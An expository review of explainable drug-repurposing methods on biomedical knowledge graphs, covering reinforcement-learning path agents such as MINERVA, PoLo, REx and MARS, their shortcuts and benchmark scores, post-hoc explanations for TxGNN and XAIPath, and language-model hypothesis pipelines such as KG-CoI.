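Hetionet's nodes have 96 links each on average, so a walk of three steps has nearly 900,000 possible courses from a typical starting point. Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2017), in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer*, trained a neural network to choose among them. Their system, MINERVA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards they bring. For drug repurposing it works like this:

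1. The agent starts at the drug. Its input covers the question (what does this drug treat?) and its present position, but not the answer.
2. The network gives a probability to every link that leaves the current node, and to staying put. The program draws one option according to these probabilities. The agent may also follow a link backwards, for instance from a side effect to another drug that causes it.
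3. A second network, of a type known as an LSTM, condenses the walk so far into a vector, which influences the next choice.
4. After a fixed number of steps, three in the Hetionet experiments, the walk ends. The agent earns 1 if it stands on a disease that the drug is known to treat, and 0 otherwise.
5. Training makes the choices in rewarded walks more probable, and the cycle starts again.

One path on Hetionet that would earn the reward runs

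sorafenib –binds→ AURKC ←binds– pazopanib –treats→ kidney cancer

Both drugs bind the protein encoded by the gene AURKC, and both treat kidney cancer. Once trained, the system searches for the most probable paths from a drug and ranks diseases by the probability of the paths that lead to them. If the three choices above had probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the path's probability would be their product, 0.01, and kidney cancer would rank above any disease whose best path had a lower probability.

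The path therefore determines the rank, so it is a real trace, but only of the agent's moves. The probabilities come from vectors and learned weights, which are no easier to interpret than TransE's embeddings. A pharmacologist can see that the agent went through AURKC, but not why it chose AURKC over the hundreds of other available links. The agent might have learned that shared targets matter, or merely that pazopanib's side of the graph leads to many cancers.

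### Bonuses for approved rules and for specific nodes

With MINERVA's reward, any route to the right disease is as good as any other. Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, tried to make the agent prefer sensible routes. Their system, PoLo, takes ten of Project Rephetio's metapaths as rules and pays a bonus for walks that match one. The bonus depends on the rule's confidence, which they estimated from 5,000 sampled paths per rule. Four of the ten show the range:

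- 0.446: the drug belongs to the same pharmacological class as another drug that treats the disease.
- 0.184: the drug binds the protein of a gene associated with the disease.
- 0.058: the drug shares a side effect with another drug that treats the disease.
- 0.004: the drug binds the protein of a gene that is active in a part of the body where the disease occurs.

The full reward for a walk is

R = 1[right disease] + b · λ · s(M)

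The first term is MINERVA's reward. The second is a bonus for a walk that matches a rule M with confidence s(M). The number λ sets the size of the bonus, and b determines whether a walk to the wrong disease can still receive it. Liu and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 5. With λ = 5, a successful walk through a shared drug class earns 1 + 5 × 0.446 = 3.23, one through a shared side effect earns 1.29, and one that matches no rule earns 1.

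Nunes and colleagues kept the walking agent for REx but rewarded specific detail in place of approved rules. They measure how specific a node v is by its information content:

IC(v) = −log(deg(v) / |G|)

Here deg(v) is the node's degree and |G| is the number of triples in the graph. On Hetionet, with natural logarithms, a node with 10 links has an information content of 12.3, a gene with the average 123 links has 9.8, and a hub with 10,000 links has 5.4. REx averages these values along the path and gives the agent the result as a reward only if it reached the right disease. The agent also stops as soon as it gets there, whereas MINERVA's agent could leave or loop.

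A node's degree partly reflects how much scientists have studied it and whether a database lists near-identical things separately. Nunes and colleagues therefore group similar nodes into clusters and, in the final version, count a cluster's links separately for each type of relation. These adjustments don't make a path mechanistic, because an obscure side effect that two drugs share can have a higher information content than the highly connected protein through which both act. The reward therefore doesn't steer REx away from paths like the one from vincristine through nerve damage.

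### The scores on Hetionet

The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Nunes and colleagues used the same test, which hides 151 of Hetionet's 755 treatments. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks:

| Method | How it ranks diseases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | Embedding, no path | 0.205 |
| AnyBURL | Best mined rule | 0.322 |
| MINERVA | Walk, rewarded for arriving | 0.370 |
| PoLo | Walk, with a bonus for approved rules | 0.402 |
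| REx | Walk, rewarded for specific nodes | 0.427 |

At first sight, an explainable system can also predict better. Liu and colleagues remark on this because people usually expect a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. They suggest that embeddings do badly because they mainly fit direct links, while most useful drug-disease patterns are at least two links long.

The differences among the walking agents are small, though. PoLo and REx are 0.025 apart, which is equivalent to moving seven or eight of the 151 test pairs from second place to first. REx's own results also give little reason to credit the information-content formula for the improvement. REx scores 0.392 without any reward for specific nodes and 0.391 with the plain formula. Only the version with clusters and relation types reaches 0.427. A version without either the specificity reward or the early stop, which leaves MINERVA's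 simple reward, still scores 0.404. More than half of REx's lead over MINERVA must therefore come from something else, perhaps details of the training. On a second graph, PrimeKG, removing the specificity reward makes no difference (0.376 either way), but on a third, OREGANO, removing it lowers the score from 0.278 to 0.244. PoLo's bonus doesn't help on PrimeKG either, where PoLo scores 0.344 and MINERVA 0.359.

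The advantage of walking agents over mined rules is even less certain. *Explainable drug repurposing via path based knowledge graph completion* (Jiménez, Merino and colleagues, 2024) tested several of the same methods on a different split of Hetionet's treatments, with 82 test pairs. MINERVA, the walking agent, scored 0.359, much as before, but AnyBURL, which mines rules, scored 0.520. The paper's own system, XG4Repo, scored 0.612. It uses a neural network to propose rules and a second component to learn how much to rely on each. The rule-based methods' confidence intervals overlap because the test is so small, but all of these methods scored higher than MINERVA.

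Jiménez and colleagues also list the rules behind individual proposals. For the chemotherapy drug epirubicin, the rule about shared side effects was the most influential for both breast cancer and lung cancer, which the drug does treat. But several of the models they compared proposed prednisone for osteoporosis, which is a side effect of prednisone.

### What the walks in MARS looked like

Liu and colleagues had already reported that 37.3% of PoLo's test walks followed the side-effect rule and 41.7% followed any of the ten rules. That one rule therefore accounted for almost nine-tenths of the walks that followed a rule, even though it was one of the weaker ones, with a confidence of 0.058. MINERVA, which received no bonus, followed the same ten rules in 36.9% of its walks, which suggests that the bonus had changed little.

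DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, tested this properly. Two of them had also written the survey of neuro-symbolic reasoning on graphs, and they built MARS to find drug mechanisms, expecting rules to help. They assembled a graph called MoA-net from 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes such as inflammation. The task is to predict which processes a drug induces, in the graph's broad sense of affecting them, and to do it by a route like this one:

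cortisone acetate –upregulates→ glucocorticoid receptor –interacts→ COX –participates→ inflammation

The enzyme COX helps produce inflammation, and the drug reduces inflammation by acting on the receptor, which in turn suppresses COX. MARS has six rules of this kind. In each, the drug raises or lowers the activity of a protein, which affects the process directly or through one or two other proteins. DeLong and colleagues left out all rules based on what similar drugs do, because a new compound has no record of side effects or approved uses to compare with theirs.

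MARS uses PoLo's reward, with the bonus payable only on success, and adds a way to learn the rules' weights. Each weight starts at 0.5. After every batch of training walks, the program cuts the successful ones into overlapping pieces of two links and compares how often each piece occurred with the average. For each rule it multiplies the ratios of the rule's pieces to get a number μ, and changes the weight w accordingly:

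w ← w + 2αw(μ − 1)/(μ + 1)

The constant α keeps each change in weight small. With α = 0.001, the value used in the final version, a rule's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5006 if μ = 4 and falls if μ is below 1. A learned weight therefore reflects how closely the successful walks resembled the rule, not whether the rule is biologically sound.

When DeLong and colleagues looked at the recorded walks, most had ignored all six rules. The commonest pattern was

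induces(drug 1, process 2) ← induces(drug 1, process 1) ∧ induces(drug 2, process 1) ∧ induces(drug 2, process 2)

In words, if two drugs share one effect, they probably share another. The agent could take this route because it could follow links backwards, from a process to the other drugs that induce it. PoLo behaved the same way on this graph. The learned weights may help explain this, since rules that passed through two successive protein interactions had the lowest weights in every run.

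Next they shuffled the graph by repeatedly taking two links of the same type and swapping their ends, so that "drug A acts on protein X" and "drug B acts on protein Y" become "drug A acts on protein Y" and "drug B acts on protein X". Every node keeps its degree, but the links no longer reflect real biology. The scores barely changed, so most of what the agent had learned to use did not depend on the biology. The obvious candidate is degree.

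The favourite pattern could be exploiting degree bias, the tendency to favour processes with many links. Its last step goes from some drug to one of the processes that the drug induces. In a shuffled graph, such a step lands on each process roughly in proportion to the number of drugs linked to it. A process with 80 of the graph's 1,622 drug links would come up about 5% of the time, and one with four links about 0.25% of the time. With only 86 processes to choose from, a list that puts the processes with the most links first can score quite well without any information about the drug in question.

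DeLong and colleagues then blocked the pattern by removing the backward links. The mean reciprocal rank fell below 0.1, so on the full graph the agent had little ability to use the rules instead.

DeLong and colleagues also retrained PoLo on Hetionet using only mechanistic rules, which removed the side-effect rule that had seemed to guide it. It scored 0.431, with a standard deviation of 0.035 across runs, compared with the published 0.402. It still used the side-effect pattern most, so the rule was not why Liu and colleagues' agent had followed that path, nor was it needed for the score. The new score is also slightly above REx's 0.427, another sign that these systems perform similarly. DeLong and colleagues report the shuffling test only for MoA-net, so their evidence on Hetionet is that the rule was unnecessary, which is a weaker finding than degree bias.

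### Why the agent passed up the larger reward

MARS gives a large bonus to successful walks that follow a rule. The final version uses λ = 10, so a successful walk that follows a rule with weight 0.5 receives a reward of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, compared with 1 for a successful walk by any other route. But the agent learns from its average reward over all walks, including the many that receive nothing.

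Suppose, hypothetically, that walks through a shared effect reach a correct process 20% of the time and walks that follow a rule do so 2% of the time. If the reward for a correct walk is 1 for the first kind and 6 for the second, the average rewards are 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 and 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, so training pushes the agent away from the rules. Training would favor the rules only if rule-following walks succeeded more than one-sixth as often as shared-effect walks, which here means more than 3.3% of the time.

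Low hit rates are unsurprising on MoA-net. Protein interactions make up 90% of its links, and each protein interacts with about 19 others on average, so two successive interactions can lead to some 350 proteins, few of which are relevant to the process in question. The learned weights can lower hit rates further. If successful walks seldom resemble a rule, its weight falls, which shrinks the bonus and makes the agent even less likely to try it.

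Liu and colleagues' search for good settings included the option of giving the bonus to unsuccessful walks as well. This would stop the avoidance, but any walk of the right shape would then receive 5, and finding the right answer would add only 1. The agent could score very well by producing mechanistic paths to the wrong processes.

Bertl and Sinno, in *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, conclude from MARS that such systems remain open to shortcuts unless the biological constraints are carefully enforced. A bonus doesn't enforce them, because the agent can still take paths that don't earn it. A variant of PoLo comes closer by discarding every path that doesn't match one of the ten rules before it ranks the diseases, which raises its score on Hetionet from 0.402 to 0.430. But the side-effect paths match the rules, so the filter keeps them.

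### The repair

DeLong and colleagues thinned out the part of the graph where the agent got lost, removing interactions between the most connected proteins until 10,000 of the original 86,786 remained. On this trimmed graph, the rules reached their targets often enough to be worth following. MARS now followed them even after the backward links were restored, and shuffling the links sharply lowered its scores, as expected if the content of the links matters.

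DrugMechDB, an expert-curated database, gives the accepted mechanism for 33 of the drug-process pairs in the trimmed test set, and MARS recovered the right sequence of proteins for all 33. For example, norethisterone, a synthetic hormone, helps with heavy menstrual bleeding by activating the progesterone receptor, which interacts with gonadotropin-releasing hormone, which takes part in the secretion of luteinizing hormone. MINERVA failed to connect the drug and the process for the longer mechanisms. However, MARS records every successful walk as a possible mechanism, so the right one may not have been its only suggestion or its first. All 33 mechanisms were also already known, whereas a new compound would have no database entry to show which path was right.

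The trimming also removed test pairs that were no longer connected by a directed path of up to four links, leaving around 100 of the original 320 or so. DeLong and colleagues tested on 100 pairs sampled from the full graph and found that a smaller test set alone does not raise the scores. However, the trimmed test still has the advantage that every remaining pair has a directed path for the agent to find. Trimming also discards nearly nine-tenths of the recorded protein interactions, based on how well connected the proteins are rather than whether the interactions are doubtful. DeLong and colleagues accept that this wastes information, and suggest adding REx's information content to the reward instead.

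On the trimmed graph, MINERVA, which has no rules, scores 0.450 and MARS scores 0.395 when all predictions count. When only predictions that follow a mechanistic rule count, MARS leads with 0.535, while PoLo scores 0.198 and MINERVA 0.137. But path counting in the style of Project Rephetio, using the same six rules and no neural network, scores 0.508. It places the right answer in the top ten 78.0% of the time, compared with 78.8% for MARS. So most of what MARS achieves with rules comes from having the right rules on a manageable graph, and the trained agent adds a little. A laboratory that wants mechanistic paths could get nearly the same ranking from path counting, which has no hidden choices to explain.

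### Reasoning shortcuts in general

MARS is an example of a wider problem. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) worked out the theory for systems in which a neural network recognises concepts in an image and explicit rules derive an answer from them. The training data usually give only the final answers, so the network has to learn the concepts without labels for them. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong reading of the concepts that fits the training answers as well as any reading can. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the system makes no errors to learn from.

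Their standard example is adding handwritten digits. The network looks at two images, the rule adds up the two digits it reads, and training reveals only whether the total is right. Suppose the training set contains just four sums, which come from an experiment in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023):

- 0 + 6 = 6
- 4 + 6 = 10
- 2 + 8 = 10
- 4 + 8 = 12

That makes four equations for five unknown readings, so the training data can't determine them. A network that reads 0 as 5, 6 as 1, 4 as 9, 2 as 7 and 8 as 3 misreads every digit but still gets every total right, because 5 + 1 = 6, 9 + 1 = 10, 7 + 3 = 10 and 9 + 3 = 12. It would explain the first answer as "5 plus 1 makes 6", which is correct arithmetic on the wrong digits.

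Marconato and colleagues show how to count such solutions. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α a way of reading them, and β the rule that computes the answer. Then the count is the number of readings α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

If each digit always gets the same reading between 0 and 9, six ways of reading the digits fit the training sums in the example, and five of them are shortcuts. The fault shows only when the questions change. For 0 + 2, the network above computes 5 + 7 and answers 12. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 to the training set rules out all five shortcuts. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) points out that the usual version of this benchmark trains on every combination of digits and provably has no shortcuts.

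A more worrying example is a self-driving car whose rule is to stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time it should. But in an emergency, an ambulance that uses the same network and is allowed to pass red lights will not stop for pedestrians.

Removing shortcuts takes extra information. Researchers can train the system on several tasks that use the same concepts, such as both the sum and the product of the digits, or tell it what some of the concepts are. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports good results on a restricted digit task with a single labelled image for each digit. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means there is probably no test that is fast in every case. An overview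 by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), stresses that high accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut, and that preventing shortcuts without expensive labelling remains an open problem.

The match with drug graphs is close but not exact. A graph's symbols have fixed meanings from the start, so an agent can't change which drug the vincristine node represents. The training answers don't specify which path the agent should take, however. Several kinds of path lead to the right disease or process, the basic reward is the same for all of them, and the agent settles on whichever kind reaches the right answer most often.

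Wrong routes are also harder to identify. Reading a 6 as a 1 is an error, but two drugs that share one effect may well share another because they act on the same protein. DeLong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether every prediction made from a shared effect is a shortcut. Such a prediction may be a good lead for an approved drug with a long record, but it is no use for a new compound, and it is not evidence of a mechanism in either case.

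### Did inspection catch the fault?

DeLong and colleagues noticed the shortcut because MARS displays its walks and rule weights, and they doubt anyone would have identified it in a black box. Their argument has some merit. The walks showed which pattern the agent favored, and the low weights on protein interactions suggested where its walks were going wrong and therefore what to trim. A single score from an embedding would have provided neither clue.

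PoLo's paths had been open to inspection since 2021, but they were misleading. The agent often followed the side-effect pattern, which was on its list of rules, and its scores were good. According to DeLong and colleagues, the pattern's frequency had been taken as confirmation that the agent was using its rules. Only retraining the agent without that rule showed that the rule made no difference.

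Researchers settled what the models relied on by shuffling the links, removing the backward ones, and taking away a rule. None of these tests requires a readable model. If TransE is trained on a shuffled graph and its score doesn't fall, it has been relying on degree. A walking agent needs the same test even though every step is visible, because the steps show where the agent went but not why.

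## Explanations extracted from a graph neural network after it has predicted

A graph neural network doesn't follow a path to its prediction, so anyone who wants a path as an explanation has to extract one afterwards. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes a leading example, TxGNN, which was designed for diseases with few or no treatments. Its graph contains 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug.

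### How TxGNN ranks drugs

TxGNN works on PrimeKG, which has 123,527 nodes and 8,063,026 links of 29 types. Every node starts with a vector of random numbers. In each round of message passing, node v receives a message from each neighbour u and updates its vector h:

h(v) ← h(v) + Σᵣ [average of Wᵣh(u) over the neighbours u that relation r links to v]

Wᵣ is a table of learned weights for relation r, so genes and symptoms affect a disease's vector differently. Because the network averages, one gene among 200 counts for much less than one gene among two. The network first learns to predict links of every type, then concentrates on links between drugs and diseases.

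A rare disease with few links gets an uninformative vector, so TxGNN borrows from similar diseases. It counts the neighbours that two diseases share among genes, symptoms, environmental exposures and other diseases, then averages the vectors of the most similar diseases, weighted by these counts. If a disease shares six neighbours with disease A and two with disease B, A supplies three-quarters of the borrowed vector. The share c of the final vector that TxGNN borrows depends on the disease's number of links, n:

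c = 0.7 · exp(−0.7n) + 0.2

A disease with no links gets 90% of its vector from other diseases, one with a single link gets 55%, and one with five gets 22%. The share never falls below 20%, even for the most studied diseases.

TxGNN scores a drug-disease pair from the weighted products of their two vectors, as Sosa and colleagues' model does, and converts the score into a probability. One set of weights gives the probability that the drug treats the disease, and another gives the probability that it is contraindicated, meaning that patients with the disease should not take it.

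In a standard test, the area under TxGNN's precision-recall curve was 0.913, compared with 0.873 for the best of eight other methods. Huang and colleagues consider that test too easy, because a model trained on data showing that an antidepressant treats depression can predict that it also treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. When they hid all the known drugs for the test diseases, TxGNN's lead over the next best method grew to 19%.

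### How GraphMask chooses the links to display

To explain the scores, Huang and colleagues use GraphMask, a method that Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, developed for language-processing networks. Huang and colleagues call it "self-explanatory", but Schlichtkrull and colleagues call it post-hoc, which is more accurate because it starts work only after the predictor has finished training:

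1. TxGNN's weights stay fixed.
2. For each link in each round of message passing, a small additional network reads the messages from both ends and gives the link an importance between 0 and 1.
3. If the importance is 0.5 or less, GraphMask replaces the link's message with a stand-in vector that is the same for all links of that type.
4. TxGNN recomputes its predictions. Training rewards GraphMask for replacing as many messages as possible while keeping the predictions within a set margin of the originals.

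The user then sees paths between the drug and the disease made of links above a chosen level of importance.

GraphMask trains one small network for all predictions to avoid what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. *GNNExplainer* (2019), a widely used alternative, fits a separate mask to each prediction, which can pick out a few links that reproduce the answer even though the network used many others. Schlichtkrull and colleagues demonstrated this on a network that had to decide whether a small graph had more links of one colour than of another. The network has to count both colours, but a single link of the more common colour is enough to reproduce its answer. GNNExplainer recovered only 16.8% of the links that mattered. GraphMask recovered all of them, but only 26.2% when it was fitted to each example separately.

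In TxGNN, the drawback of this remedy is that a link has the same importance whether the user asks about a sleeping pill or an antibiotic. TxGNN's message passing doesn't depend on the chosen drug and disease, and GraphMask scores each link using only the messages at its two ends. By contrast, one of the language networks that Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied adds the question to every node's vector, so the mask can change with the question. TxGNN's mask describes what the model uses across its predictions in general, and the display shows whichever of the remaining links join the chosen pair.

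GraphMask's ratings also don't cover the borrowing step, which comes after message passing. If a drug scores highly because it suits a similar disease, the links responsible may be those around the other disease, and the displayed path might not include them.

### What the faithfulness tests measured

GraphMask rated an average of 14.9% of the links, about 1.2 million, above 0.5. When Huang and colleagues kept only these links, the area under the precision-recall curve barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886. When they kept only the other 85.1%, it dropped to 0.628. If the test had one false pair for every true one, a random ordering would score 0.5, so the model would have lost most of its advantage over chance.

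The score of 0.886 is partly a result of GraphMask's training, which keeps the predictions close to the originals. But that training does not require the discarded links to perform so badly on their own. TxGNN evidently relies on a minority of its links, and GraphMask identified them. GraphMask's ratings also changed less than those of GNNExplainer and two other methods when Huang and colleagues randomly altered the graph.

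These tests provide little evidence about any single path, because they kept or removed more than a million links at once and a displayed path has only a few. Removing one path might leave the score unchanged if hundreds of others still join the drug to the disease. The results are also averages over many pairs, so individual drugs could move up or down the ranking without changing the average much. To test one path, researchers would have to remove only its links and compare the effect with that of removing other, equally well-connected links.

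Researchers who test an explanation by removing links must decide what removal means. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish between deleting a link from the graph and silencing its message. The two can give different results in a network that averages messages, as TxGNN does. If a node receives the messages 9, 3 and 3, their average is 5. Deleting the link that carries the 9 lowers the average to 3, but replacing the 9 with 0 lowers it to 2. Di Mauro and colleagues built a ranking of links for each kind of removal and tested both rankings on other types of network. In nine of 11 cases, each ranking looked more faithful under the kind of removal used to build it. They also cite researchers who constructed explanations that score well on faithfulness tests without explaining the model. A survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across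 Domains* (2026), describes distinguishing faithful explanations from merely plausible ones as an unsolved problem.

### Zolpidem for Kleefstra syndrome

Kleefstra syndrome is a rare condition, caused by mutations in the gene EHMT1, that leads to delayed speech, autism and weak muscle tone in childhood. TxGNN's top suggestion for it is zolpidem, a sleeping pill, with a score of 0.917. The explainer displays two paths:

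- Kleefstra syndrome – EHMT1 – prefrontal cortex – GABRA1 – zolpidem
- Kleefstra syndrome – intellectual disability – autism susceptibility – GABRA1 – zolpidem

GABRA1 encodes part of the GABA-A receptor, which dampens the activity of nerve cells. Zolpidem strengthens this dampening, which is why it puts people to sleep. (The paper's text instead names GABRG2, which encodes another part of the same receptor.)

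Huang and colleagues acknowledge that zolpidem, a sedative, at first seemed a poor choice for an underdeveloped brain with dormant pathways. But they cite reports that it can have the opposite effect, temporarily restoring speech, movement and alertness in some people with severe brain injuries or developmental disorders. Their sources are a systematic review from 2017, a case report with brain imaging and a study of the drug's effects after traumatic brain injury. They then write that the explainer indicated that zolpidem might reduce susceptibility to autism and improve prefrontal cortex function.

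But the words "reduce" and "improve" are theirs. The links record only that a gene is active in a tissue, that a gene has some association with a condition, and that a drug has some connection with a protein. A physician who knew nothing of the unusual reports could read the same path as a warning that zolpidem suppresses activity in the prefrontal cortex, where these patients can least tolerate it. Flumazenil, which blocks zolpidem's effect, acts on the same receptor, so a graph with such links could produce the same path for both drugs. By Boge and Mosig's measure, the path is no evidence that zolpidem helps rather than harms, because it would exist in either case.

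TxGNN scores treatment and contraindication separately, but it distinguishes them mainly through the weights in its final step, which do not appear in any of the explanatory paths.

The path through the prefrontal cortex isn't specific either. Thousands of genes are active there, so a similar path could link Kleefstra syndrome to a large share of the drugs that act on the brain. Another example from Huang and colleagues has the same weakness. It matches the acne drug tretinoin to Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and part of the explanation runs through albumin, a blood protein that carries many different drugs.

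Zolpidem may still be worth trying, and the path did include the receptor it acts through. But the case for trying it comes from the clinical reports, which someone could have found by searching for the drug's name alongside brain disorders. Huang and colleagues do not describe a similar search for patients whom zolpidem made worse.

### XAIPath

A more recent system, XAIPath, tests paths individually. Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández trained a graph neural network on NeDRex, a graph with 413,212 nodes (*Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, 2026). To explain a prediction, XAIPath lists every path between the drug and the disease up to a size limit. It then runs the network on each path as though that path were the whole graph, and ranks the paths by the score the network gives the drug-disease pair.

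The number of paths grows quickly with the size limit. For diabetes and the drug albiglutide, it rises from 289 at a limit of five to 892,956 at six, and the full search takes 44 hours. A faster version takes about 44 minutes. It drops nodes with more than 1,000 neighbours and groups paths into clusters by the elements they share. The network scores each cluster as a small graph, and XAIPath examines individual paths only in the best one. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues present the clusters as alternative mechanistic hypotheses, but grouping by shared elements could split one mechanism between clusters, and a cluster need not contain a mechanism at all.

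Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues compared the results with DrugMechDB, the curated database that DeLong and colleagues had used for MARS. Of the 341 curated explanations they adapted, only 82 existed as paths in NeDRex, so for the other three-quarters no ranking method could have found the accepted answer. The full search put the right path first in 52% of the 82 cases. The clustered version lost 20 of those cases and put the right path first in 71% of the remaining 62. On the same 62, the full search scored 70%, a difference of less than one case. Clustering saves time, but nearly all of its apparent gain in accuracy, which the researchers attribute to better ranking, comes from dropping hard cases.

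To test whether the network's predictions depend on the displayed path, they removed the top path, about three links, for each of 3,480 drug-disease pairs. The AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.945, which is a substantial drop for so few links and more direct evidence than TxGNN's tests provide. They didn't compare this with removing three other links near the same drug and disease, though, so some of the drop may come from losing any nearby links. Among the top ten drugs for malaria, removing the path lowered the score by between 0.05% and 14.12%, so at least one prediction barely depended on the displayed path.

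In another test, Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues removed a random 10% of the graph's nodes, sparing drugs and diseases, and 98.2% of the top explanations for 100 pairs stayed the same. This is probably because most of these paths ran only through other drugs and diseases, though the researchers take it as a sign of consistency. If each path had included even one gene or protein, about 10% of the explanations should have lost a node and changed. When the researchers instead replaced 10% of the links, 62.8% of the explanations stayed the same. The new explanations mostly had the same types of node as the old ones but different particular nodes, and for a pharmacologist a different gene means a different mechanism.

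The examples that Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues published also tend to rely on analogy. The explanations link albiglutide to another drug that treats the same condition, hydrotalcite to a chemically similar drug, and lumefantrine to a drug with the same target. They see no biological logic in the path between capecitabine, a cancer drug, and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and suggest that researchers could discard such candidates. That is a sensible use of an explanation, but if the path isn't faithful to how the model made its prediction, the path's lack of biological logic doesn't prove that the prediction is baseless.

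The paper's abstract says that the literature supported most high-scoring predictions. But the discussion gives literature support for 31.3% of the top ten drugs for 15 diseases, and no reported association for 51.3%.

### Extracted paths compared with predicted paths

Models that use paths to predict can now be highly accurate. *Enhancing link prediction in biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet* describes a graph neural network that represents a drug and a disease by the paths between them, instead of giving each its own vector. It outperformed TxGNN on all five groups of diseases in a test that, according to the preprint, *BioPathNet*, follows TxGNN's procedure for hiding treatments and related data. However, it takes more computing time, and on another task one ordinary network trained up to 20 times faster. BioPathNet can display influential paths, but it computes its score from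 many paths at once, so choosing a few to show is still a form of extraction. The walking agents MINERVA, PoLo and REx are harder to compare with TxGNN, because their published scores on PrimeKG are mean reciprocal ranks and TxGNN's are areas under the precision-recall curve.

TxGNN covers more pairs of drugs and diseases than a walking agent, which can propose only what it can reach in a few steps. TxGNN can score all 136 million pairs in its graph, even when the disease has no links. It ranks drugs for such a disease using information borrowed from other diseases, but there is no path to show as an explanation.

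Walking agents give more faithful explanations than methods that extract them after prediction, because the path the agent followed determined the rank. However, the final display may include nodes that the agent never visited. In REx, Nunes and colleagues keep the most specific path of each pattern, merge these paths into one graph, and add the closest shared category for each pair of neighbouring nodes, which may not have been on the agent's path. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) presents a graph neural network whose explanations are designed to reflect its actual computation instead of a separately trained approximation.

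A faithful path can have the same faults as an extracted one. In *Explainable Biomedical Recommendations via Reinforcement Learning Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2021), 71.7% of MINERVA's repurposing paths on a graph derived from Hetionet followed a single pattern, in which the drug treats one disease, which shares a gene with another. The path from acetazolamide to ALS followed this pattern. Only 1.2% of MINERVA's paths ran from the drug to a gene whose protein it binds, and then to the disease.

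## Language models that reason with a knowledge graph

In the vincristine and zolpidem examples, the researchers explained why a chain of links was a reason to try the drug. A language model can write such an explanation for every candidate, and it can also propose the hypothesis. The graph is used to supply the model with facts and to help detect fabricated ones in its output.

### The common pipeline

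Most of these systems follow some or all of the same six steps. At each step, either a program operates on symbols or a language model predicts text.

1. Build a graph from papers or databases. Nobody infers a hypothesis at this point, but any extraction errors carry over into the later steps.
2. Select the part of the graph that bears on the question. A program can list every chain up to a set length between two nodes. That is a symbolic operation, though a simple one, because it finds chains without judging what they support. In *BioDisco* (2025), a language model instead picks five to ten relevant nodes from a list, so a neural network makes the selection.
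3. Turn the selected triples into sentences and add them to the prompt. From here on the graph is only text, and nothing forces the model to use it.
4. Ask the language model for a hypothesis and a rationale. *BioDisco* asks for up to three hypotheses, each a testable sentence of at most 30 words. No symbolic inference takes place.
5. Check the claims. A program can look up whether the graph joins two things that a claim mentions. The lookup is symbolic, but a second language model often decides whether the triple supports the claim.
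6. Revise. The language model writes again with different material or with comments from a reviewer, which is usually another language model. Some systems, such as HypoChainer, involve a scientist.

These systems are neuro-symbolic because a graph helps produce or check the output, but the symbolic part is mostly search and lookup. None of the steps derives the hypothesis by applying a rule to triples, which is how AnyBURL works.

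### KG-CoI

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models*, describe an early system of this kind, KG-CoI (the letters stand for "knowledge grounded chain of ideas"). It answers questions about whether one thing stimulates another, inhibits it or has no relation to it. One question concerns carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that damages the liver, and SLC17A5, a gene for a protein that transports sialic acid. KG-CoI searches PubTator 3.0, a graph of relations that software extracted from biomedical articles, and finds chains such as

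carbon tetrachloride –causes→ liver failure –associated with– SLC17A5

A language model uses the question and the chains to write search keywords, which retrieve abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical articles. The model then receives the chains and the abstracts, and reasons one step at a time towards an answer. For each step, software picks out the biological terms and looks up the direct links between them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether any of those links supports the step. A step s scores 1 if at least one link supports it and 0 otherwise. The average over all N steps is what Xiong and colleagues call the confidence of the hypothesis H:

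confidence(H) = (1/N) · Σ correctness(sᵢ)

If two steps out of five have support, the confidence is 0.4.

For carbon tetrachloride, the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered "stimulate", which matches the graph. It reasoned that the chemical causes liver injury and that the gene is associated with liver disease. A triple supports each step, but neither step shows whether the chemical raises or lowers the gene's activity, so they would support "inhibit" equally well. KG-CoI checks each step but not whether the answer follows from the steps.

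The test has 300 questions, 100 for each of the three possible answers. GPT-4o got 74.3% right when it reasoned from its own knowledge, 75.7% when it also had abstracts, and 86.0% with the full KG-CoI system. Without the graph, KG-CoI got 74.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from the graph. The smallest model gained much less, rising from 68.7% with abstracts to 70.3% with KG-CoI.

The comparison with the language model without the graph is fair in that both versions have the same training. But the test is a poor imitation of discovery. Xiong and colleagues looked for links by following the most frequently cited relations, then deleted those links from the graph. The articles that report the links stayed in PubMed and probably in the models' training data, so a model could answer many of the questions from memory. The pairs with no relation were random pairs without a direct link, and they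 probably have fewer short chains between them than related pairs do. If so, a model could do well by treating the presence of chains as a sign of a relation.

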